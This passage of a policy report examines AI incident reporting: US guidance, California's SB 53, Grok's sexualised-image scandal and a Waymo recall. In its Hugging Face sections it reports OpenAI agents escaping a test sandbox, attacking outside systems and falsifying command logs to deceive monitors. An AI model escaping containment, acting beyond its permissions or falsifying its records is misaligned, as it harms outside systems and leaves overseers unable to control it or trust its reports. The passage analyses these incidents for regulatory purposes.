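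The agencies also advise developers to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before they restart. Developers would check most of these repairs themselves, though the agencies encourage partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators.

Ariel Parnes argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) that the advice leaves victims dangerously exposed. The Medicare case shows why that is a fair worry. The agencies sensibly place coordination with affected parties before notice to the government, but the guidance is voluntary, so a victim can't demand a report. The victim may not even know there is something to ask about.

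In November NIST published the findings of a workshop it held in May with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes updating its general advice on responding to cyber incidents and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

### From warnings to protection

The Super Intelligence Force changed its approach within about five weeks. At a closed-door White House meeting on 12 November, officials advised federal agencies to explicitly limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical security incidents. The limits would last 12 months, possibly longer. The officials argued that the agencies' earlier standards for taking action might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information.

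That account comes from *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the website of the software company Emergent that relies on an unnamed administration official. It calls the reports voluntary, although in October the force had called them an obligation. It also calls the advice a recommendation that agencies will carry out at different speeds, so a company can't safely assume that every regulator will follow it. The word "regulatory" matters because a limit on regulators' actions wouldn't stop a victim from suing.

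Separately, on 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance that federal prosecutors will use to assess compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use advanced AI. Officials emphasised controls on agents, real-time monitoring of their impact and independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). This gives companies a reason to install controls before anything goes wrong, regardless of any protection they later get for reporting.

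Many escapes would still be hard to prosecute. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta point out that when an AI system acts by itself, nobody can be identified as clearly responsible.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and compel testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices. The investigation it announced on 30 September covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Before the November meeting, the FTC had also signalled possible legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to Emergent.

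The FTC protects consumers, not government agencies like Services Australia and the State Department, but it could still use the incidents as evidence. If a company's records showed that its staff knew a model ignored restrictions while the company marketed it as safe, the FTC might be able to argue that the company had deceived customers. The FTC would need to know what engineers found and when, and an honest incident report contains those facts.

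Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is involved in both efforts. He is one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the November meeting at which officials urged agencies to limit liability. He could help make the two policies consistent, but companies have reason to wonder whether what they tell the force will reach FTC investigators.

### Should a report protect the company that makes it?

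The argument for protection is that outsiders can see little of these events and depend on developers to report them. The State Department saw the 20 visa applications only as incomplete forms, and it would have had trouble tracing them to a model under test without Anthropic's records. Near misses are even harder to find from outside. If the government wants to learn of such events while there is time to warn others, it needs engineers to write down what failed without first asking a lawyer how each sentence would sound in court. GovAI recommends finding ways to encourage such early, candid reports.

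Suppose a company expects that reporting an escape will cost it $20 million in penalties, and thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody else will discover the escape. Saying nothing is cheaper on average unless the penalty for concealment is more than $200 million. The White House's October statement set no penalty for concealment. Protecting companies that report escapes would give them more reason to report by reducing the $20 million.

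Enforcement can give companies more reason to disclose by imposing a large, certain penalty for concealment, and investigators with subpoenas are more likely to discover what a company has hidden. A promise of leniency will not get a company to reveal an embarrassing security alert that it has left out of everything it publishes, so officials may have to demand the records and question the people who were on call.

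An unconditional promise of leniency could also be unfair to the victims, because it would reward late reports as generously as prompt ones. If OpenAI could have secured protection with its email of 10 September, it would have faced no consequences for the month's delay, and Services Australia would have paid to find and close the flaw.

Both arguments are good, and they are partly compatible. Agencies could reduce penalties for the incident itself when a company reports it within a fixed time of detecting it, tells the victim and fixes the cause. They could keep full penalties for late, misleading or incomplete reports, and keep the power to demand the underlying records to check what companies report. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have missed any reporting deadline shorter than 29 days.

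The hardest question is whether an agency may open an investigation based on a protected report. Lawyers will advise companies to disclose as little as possible if it may, but a ban could lead a company to report a serious failure mainly to keep investigators away. A rule that bars penalties based on the report alone, but allows an investigation when there is independent evidence of harm or concealment, would reduce both problems. However, the rule would bind only American agencies, so a company could still face legal action in Australia or the EU over the facts it had reported in Washington.

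## State laws on reporting AI incidents

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires AI developers to report their worst incidents to the government. The White House has only demanded such a law. California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in.

### Who reports, to whom and when

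California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any used in later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have used this channel itself. However, the office doesn't have to review reports from the public.

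A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to report, depending on how severe the violation is. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the act sets no penalty if they don't.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of an incident, according to Fischer and Presta. New York has also created an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce its law, as Matias and Zhang describe.

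California's act does not directly require a developer to repair the problems it reports. The reporting form must ask only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It need not ask about the cause or the repair. The Office of Emergency Services must "review" each developer's report, but it has no duty to investigate, reply or warn other developers. It may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

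Other developers will see only an annual summary, which the office must send to the legislature and the governor from January 2027. The summary will contain only anonymised, combined information. The New York and Illinois laws appear to have a similar gap, since GovAI lists repair plans, follow-up and shared lessons among what American state regimes still need.

### The Hugging Face breach under California's definition

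SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four clauses, and an event has to satisfy only one of them.

| Clause | What it requires | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list, but the known damage was far too small |
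| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe | Arguable |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Snow was clearly right about the three clauses that depend on physical injury or enormous losses.

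The deception clause is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require harm. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking against assigned targets, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exception too broadly when it concludes that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

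METR and Redwood found transcripts in which the agents had falsified the record of their commands, so the agents did try to deceive OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that these small experiments never fooled its monitors and so did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and a court might agree. But Snow gave his assessment 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings about the falsified records, so he may not have known about them. The office's later remark about cybersecurity incidents doesn't address deception either.

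Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that in December, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, still considered it unclear whether any of the year's incidents had required a report. A company that discovers an escape has 15 days to decide whether it must report it, though legislators could not settle that question in five months. If the company decides that it doesn't have to report the escape, nobody in the government learns that the question came up.

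### Waiting for harm

The California legislature wrote in SB 53's opening findings that timely reports would let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerge. Most of the law's definition of a reportable incident works against that aim because it covers only events that have already caused harm, and a capability can emerge long before then. Suppose one in every hundred escapes by an AI model injures someone. If developers reported only the escapes that caused injury, an average of 99 would go unreported before the state learned of one.

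California's harm-based clauses, like the EU's definition, leave out attacks that fail only because of luck or an alert victim, such as the attack on an open-source project during UK AISI's tests.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. A summary could mention an escape, but the act doesn't require developers to list events.

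State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener has an obvious interest in making that claim. An annual audit might well have missed agents that escaped in May and attacked in July, but auditors would have had a legal right to look. SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, and a California Assembly committee analysis lists their removal among the changes made to meet opposition.

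### Turning a safety plan into a promise

SB 53 has a second way of making developers act, which doesn't depend on an incident. Several large AI companies had already published plans for managing dangerous capabilities, and could ignore them without breaking any law aimed at AI. The act makes such a plan binding in four steps:

1. A large developer must write and publish a safety framework, which covers ten subjects, including how it assesses catastrophic risk and responds to critical safety incidents.
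2. It must comply with that framework.
3. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.
4. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Under SB 53, developers choose most of their own promises and California enforces them. This is the closest the law comes to requiring developers to fix problems. If a developer writes that it will fix the cause of every critical safety incident before restarting a model, the state can penalise it for restarting too early. The state has little to enforce when a developer promises only to "respond appropriately".

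Under SB 53, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they hold most of the technical expertise, while public bodies check what they claim. Legislators therefore don't have to guess which safeguards next year's models will need. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, defends it on these grounds. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check companies' claims. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

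SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage these risks when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with power to act. The law does not include outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients, even though OpenAI relied on METR to investigate its most serious incident.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) explains the evidence in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that the act requires, promising to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI would give each model a risk tier from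 one to three for each danger, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. It assessed the models under an older internal plan, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for hacking. But according to the Midas Project, the older plan includes no assessment of loss of control, which had just occurred at Hugging Face.

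OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as explaining how its practices fit particular legal requirements. That answer may be adequate for hacking, since OpenAI published a detailed assessment under another name, but it is much weaker for loss of control. If OpenAI assessed that risk as promised, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results when it released each model. If it didn't do the assessment, it seems to have broken its own framework.

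The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February. OpenAI's plan at the time called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high hacking ability. The group said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI replied that the wording of its plan was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules can benefit from unclear wording, unless the state interprets unclear promises against the company.

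The state is not publicly known to have acted on either complaint. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million. OpenAI spends about that much in six days on reviewing its agents' past activity, according to the figure it gave in Australia. The company would probably worry more about being found to have broken a safety law than about the fine.

California has used older laws to act on the Hugging Face breach itself. Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI, and the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

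Unlike a report under SB 53, Bonta's lawsuit could lead a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, because he is asking for an injunction. He has to prove his case first, and a judge would need technical help to decide which changes to order and whether OpenAI had made them. Other states can also act without an AI law. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena to OpenAI in August, after his state joined others in a letter demanding answers, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

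### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a policy brief published on 18 September, Zaheed Kara of GovAI recommends seven changes to the reporting laws in American states and the EU, each corresponding to something that went wrong in an earlier case.

| Recommendation | A case where it would have mattered |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The malicious code that a maintainer refused during UK AISI's tests |
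| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI's agents, which escaped during training runs and tests |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | METR and Redwood, which could examine only what OpenAI agreed to |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | RubyGems, which did not know whose agents had flooded it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The early messages between agents that OpenAI deleted when it rebuilt a server |
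| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | The month OpenAI waited before telling Australia about the Medicare break-in |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI's repairs, most of which no outsider has confirmed |

The last recommendation does the most to complete the feedback loop, because it gives someone outside the company a reason to follow up. It also depends on several of the others, since an official can't judge a repair plan without knowing what caused the incident, and investigators can't find the cause if the company has deleted the records.

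### Would officials drown in near misses?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, lists uses for incident reports, including spotting new risks and testing whether safeguards work. For both purposes, a near miss can be as informative as a disaster.

But a great many events could have caused harm. Developers run enormous numbers of tests, and agents try something they shouldn't in many of them. About 1,200 agents joined the message board in the Hugging Face incident alone. If the law required a report for every forbidden attempt, companies would send thousands, and officials might not read the one that mattered. Companies afraid of penalties would have good reason to report everything.

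A narrower rule would avoid most of this. A state could require a report promptly after a model acts on an outsider's system without permission or defeats a control meant to contain or monitor it. One report could cover a whole event, however many agents took part. Attempts that never got past the controls could go into a quarterly count.

Under a rule like that, OpenAI would have had something to report well before July. Some agents had used a package server to get onto the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed an agent doing so at around that time. Under California's 15-day deadline, a report would have been due in about the second week of June, a month before the intrusion at Hugging Face. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due at the end of May. But such a rule would be hard to follow, because the team would have needed to recognise that the event was reportable.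 OpenAI's security responders saw similar behaviour in June and let the test continue.

### Cost, secrecy and staff

The largest developers have a weak case for objecting to the cost. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about $400,000 in credits for their investigation, a small amount for a company of its size. Preserving data could cost much more, because OpenAI's review of its past activity covered billions of runs. A sensible rule would focus on runs where agents could access the internet or other people's systems.

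Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some smaller organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper. They also argue that a law based on computing power cannot account for agents. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads by itself from device to device. This worm adapted its strategy as it spread. A law that applies only to the few largest developers would not cover everyone who could release such a worm.

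Secrecy is a more serious problem. A useful report describes how an agent escaped, which could also help an attacker or a competitor. California therefore exempts incident reports from its public records law and requires officials to weigh trade secrets and security before they pass a report on. This should make companies more willing to report candidly, but it also keeps other developers from learning about faults their own models may share. The combined annual summary won't tell them much, particularly if it covers only one or two incidents.

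The state could instead send other developers a confidential technical warning and publish an account after the repair. One possible channel is the large developers' voluntary agreement to exchange such information, which the Future of Life Institute describes. Companies would still worry about lawsuits. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting them from liability that arises from taking part in the reporting system, and penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. Federal officials are trying out a version of the liability protection, but it would not bind a state prosecutor like Bonta.

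GovAI's recommendations are weakest against the objection that agencies are short of technical staff, because nearly all the recommendations would give agencies more work. An emergency office that receives a report about falsified logs has to understand it, decide whether it needs an outside investigation, and judge whether the proposed fix addresses the cause. Independent investigators can do some of this work, but someone in government still has to choose them and act on their findings.

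California has started to hire people with AI expertise. Its Office of Emergency Services now employs someone who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, and Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building a programme for AI accountability in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). A state short of experts might do best to start with a narrow definition of near misses and widen it as staff learn which reports are useful.

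### California's attempt to rewrite its law

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that include expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's life, and emergency power to order an immediate shutdown. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

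On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. This change would make the deception clause easier to satisfy, but alone it would not have made the Hugging Face breach reportable as a catastrophe, because nobody was hurt. However, the bill would also require companies to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model, and OpenAI could hardly have argued that its agents' escape did not qualify.

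AB 1 would also place evaluators inside developers, strengthen enforcement and provide for a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a sympathetic reading of the bill. Unlike METR, which needed an invitation after an incident, these evaluators would already be inside the company and could check whether it had made a promised repair.

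## Regulators in several countries and Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs if asked. Grok's account posted the pictures publicly, so regulators could learn of the problem without an incident report. X changed the product within weeks, while authorities in Europe, Asia and the United States demanded answers. But by early December 2026 neither Britain's online safety regulator nor the European Commission had decided whether X had broken the law.

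### The first weeks

xAI built Grok as a general-purpose assistant. X then embedded a version in its platform, which gave it a much larger audience, as the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* explains. Both companies are part of Musk's business group. (xAI, the SpaceXAI of earlier sections, now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.) Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia that AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) describes.

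The non-profit AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and the images Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images, 81% of them women, and people who looked 18 or younger in 2%, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

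Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. X and xAI both replied by the deadline. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X. BABL AI's *Ofcom Opens Probe into X as Global Regulators Move Against Grok* reports that India's technology ministry also warned X, and that Indian officials said the company "accepted its mistake" and promised stronger safeguards. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same on 11 January. California's attorney general investigated xAI, and Reuters reported in February that he was continuing with the case.

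The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January. On 3 February the British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating X and xAI. It is looking at how they developed and deployed Grok, including whether they used personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

### What X changed

X at first put the responsibility on users. At the start of January its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation and editing on the platform to paying users, and by 15 January it had announced two technical restrictions. Briefly's *Ofcom continues X probe despite Grok 'nudify' fix* describes them as a block on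 editing images of real people and a geoblock, or restriction by country, on generating images of people in bikinis or underwear. The geoblock applied only where such images were illegal, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

| Change | Pressure that came before it | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to users, early January | Complaints and press reports | It left the product as it was |
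| Images on X for paying users only, 9 January | Ofcom's demand for an explanation; complaints and press reports | Paying users could still make the images, Virginia alleges |
| Block on editing real people's images, by 15 January | Ofcom's investigation; pressure from California and other authorities | Reuters still obtained sexualised images; Virginia alleges that the separate app and website remained open |
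| Geoblock on underwear and swimwear images, by 15 January | The same | It gave no protection where the images were legal |
| Stricter age checks for pornography on X, by October | Ofcom found a gap | Ofcom accepted the change and is still monitoring it |

The changes in January are hard to trace to particular authorities. AsiaOne describes the payment limit as a response to the bans and investigations together, but X introduced it a day before Indonesia's ban and three days before Ofcom opened its investigation. The limit was the weakest of the product changes because Grok still generated the images for users who paid, and Virginia's lawyers say it "simply made that generation profitable".

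The best evidence on the later restrictions is a Reuters test described in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Reuters reporters got Grok to produce sexualised images of people even after telling it that the people had not consented. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok.com, and that guides to getting round the restrictions circulated openly. The deepfakes may date from before January, so Wired's finding is stronger evidence of poor removal than of a failed block.

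In February, Ofcom announced a behavioural audit in which its researchers would use Ofcom-managed accounts and devices to examine X and the version of Grok on it, according to Digital Policy Alert. This is the closest thing in the case to a check on whether the problem was fixed. But Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, gives no results for Grok's images. It reports a different fault, which allowed some unverified accounts to see pornography on X. The company fixed that fault immediately after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then narrowed its investigation to illegal content and complaints.

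### How the Digital Services Act reaches Grok

The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large platforms responsible for the systemic risks of their own services, but it does not specify which AI model they must use or how to train it. *EC probes Grok, X* (Mann, 2026) lists the articles at issue. Article 34 requires X to identify and analyse those risks, including violence against women, Article 35 requires it to take measures to reduce them, and Article 42 requires it to report its assessments to the Commission.

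Besides its yearly report, a platform must make a separate assessment before it introduces a feature with a critical impact on its risks. The European Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok and submitted the report before deployment, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). According to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, X made no such assessment, and the Commission can penalise that omission as a violation. The duty applies before anyone is hurt, unlike most incident-reporting duties in California and the EU.

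A proper assessment would have covered some fairly obvious questions, such as whether Grok would edit a stranger's photograph, whether it would refuse to undress someone, and how quickly a picture could spread once Grok had posted it. X could have had testers try a few hundred requests before giving the feature to everyone.

Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. In one, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and concluded that it had the risk under control. Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system that X had to assess. X might object that Grok is another company's product. Her argument is stronger than that objection for the Grok account on X, because the account replied to X's users and shared its images there. The standalone app is less closely tied to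 the platform, so the Commission's decision on what counts as a related system will matter more for the app.

A platform can satisfy the law without anyone fixing the model. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) applied the same duties to scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-generated fakes of public figures. The Commission suggested verifying advertisers, improving reporting tools and training reviewers, which would change the platform but not the AI systems that made the fakes.

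The Meta case also gives an idea of how long these investigations take. The Commission opened it in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding. Meta can now reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Grok case is less than a year old. According to VOI's *European Commission Opens New Investigation into Grok AI's Integration in X*, the Commission could act sooner with interim measures if X made no meaningful changes. X's January restrictions worked poorly, but they may have helped it avoid those measures.

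### The app outside the law

Britain's Online Safety Act is similarly limited. It covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom explained on 3 February that the Act generally does not cover images a chatbot creates in a private exchange without searching the internet. It does apply if other users can see the image or if the image is pornographic, and for pornographic images the company needs age checks.

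The same picture could therefore fall under different rules depending on where a user made it. If someone asked the Grok account on X to undress a colleague in a photo, X had duties to reduce the risk and remove the result. If they used the standalone Grok service, Ofcom could not investigate the creation of the image, even if it was illegal. Ofcom considered investigating xAI only over age checks for pornography. From 6 February, the person who made or requested the image would commit an offence in Britain, but that does not give Ofcom power over the model.

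In January, X announced changes to stop Grok from depicting real people in revealing clothes. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that users could still make such images through the standalone Grok app and website. Regulators had less power over those services. No public evidence shows that the company left them open for that reason, but a company that fixed only what regulators could investigate would end up with much the same result.

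The EU has since narrowed its gap with a new ban in the AI Act, which has applied since 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), published when negotiators agreed the ban, explains that it covers AI systems made to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, as well as general systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures against such use. The second part matters more for Grok, which has many other uses. The ban also lets the Commission and national authorities act directly against a developer, alongside the AI Act's powers over general-purpose models. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another prohibition when it had not finished enforcing the first law, but the new ban covers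 standalone chatbots, which a platform law may not.

### One group on both sides

Musk's group could change both the model and the platform without negotiating with a supplier. That probably helped X announce technical restrictions ten days after Ofcom first contacted it. It also meant that Grok reached the public without going through an independent customer. An unrelated platform paying xAI for Grok would have had reason to ask how it handled photographs of real people, because the platform would bear the legal risk. Virginia alleges that the group instead removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users.

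Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would struggle to test a new image editor and watch how people used it.

If a large photo-sharing platform instead licensed an image model from a separate developer, and its users started making the same kind of pictures, the platform would still have to assess and reduce the risk under the Digital Services Act. It could switch the feature off the same day, refuse uploads of real people's photographs, or screen requests with its own classifier before they reach the model. It normally couldn't retrain the model, and it might not know which safeguards the developer had already tried.

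In that case, the platform would want a contract that gave it the right to test the model before launch, notice of changes to the model's safeguards, and a named engineer who had to respond to reports of abuse. It should send its findings to the developer even after fixing its own product, because its classifier protects only its own users. A repair to the model could also protect every other deployer's users, if they received the update. A filter that X adds to Grok's account, by contrast, doesn't protect users of Grok's own app unless xAI makes the same change there.

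### Users' responsibility and free expression

The company calls sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and says that such content and explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It says it acts against accounts, notifies the police, and adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". It also wants users prosecuted. In July it sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the suit as the first such case. By late November the company had brought at least three federal lawsuits against users.

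The company's defence is poor because Grok carries out requests for such images without users having to trick it. The company is right that a person who asks for such an image is responsible for it, and that determined users will find ways past almost any safeguard. But only the company could change Grok's published instructions, which, according to Virginia's lawsuit, told it to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean someone was underage.

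Musk accused the British government of wanting to suppress free speech as X faced a possible ban, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). This is a serious objection to blocking all of X, because millions of people use it for lawful discussion. Ofcom says that blocking would affect freedom of expression and that the law sets a high bar for blocking. A court can order it only where it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. A cautious filter could also block satire, since about a third of the more than 350 well-known people AI Forensics identified in Grok's images were political figures.

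The objection is much weaker against a safeguard that stops Grok from making images that undress people without their consent. Nobody needs such an image to criticise a politician, and sexual images of children are illegal whatever the user's intent. Blocking Grok alone, as Indonesia and Malaysia did, also restricts less speech than blocking X, though it still blocks all the chatbot's lawful uses.

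### Many regulators at once

Under pressure from several regulators, X moved from warning users to restricting the product in the first half of January, before any regulator had proved a violation. Indonesia and Malaysia could cut off access, while Ofcom could eventually fine X up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue. When SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public, it put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, Clubic reports.

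But national laws tend to produce fixes that apply only within one country. Ofcom points out that the Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. A geoblock based on the user's location also does little for a victim whose abuser lives elsewhere. Someone in a country without the block could still make a sexualised image of a woman in London. X would then have a duty under British law to keep people in Britain from seeing it, but her colleagues abroad still could.

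The Commission's case prevents uneven enforcement within the EU because national regulators can't pursue the same suspected violations while it is open, as the law firm RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains. But 27 countries then have to wait for one decision, and the Commission is under pressure from the US government, which has joined Musk's attempt to overturn an earlier €120 million fine on X for breaking the Digital Services Act's transparency rules, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. That fine led X to propose measures to correct the violations, which the Commission accepted in July, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports.

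On 23 November the US states of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation. It also claims that X misled people about the January changes, so how well those changes fixed the problem is now a legal question in itself. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission has published a finding on that question.

In May, X made more measurable commitments to Ofcom on another problem, illegal hate and terrorist content. Its first quarterly report showed that it had met the agreed targets for reviewing users' reports faster, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how well X dealt with the content. For Grok, regulators could agree on a shared set of test requests and run them every month from several countries, on X and in the standalone app. The results would show whether a restriction had failed, and whether it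 had ever applied outside the country that demanded it.

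## The recall of Waymo's driving software over school buses

In December 2025 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled its driving software because its cars had been passing stopped school buses. Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, let the school district check whether the repair had worked, and they kept recording violations afterward. Waymo made the recall under a vehicle safety law, first passed by Congress in 1966, that lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) demand a company's records, require a repair, and reopen the case if the repair seems to have failed.

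### How the violations came to notice

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a school bus that was letting students off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from the press and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the evaluation, lists only this incident. But the agency thought there had very likely been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

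NHTSA's crash reporting system could not have revealed the problem. A standing order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and these reports can arrive quickly. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, NHTSA had the company's report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). But the order didn't cover the cars that passed school buses, because they hadn't hit anything.

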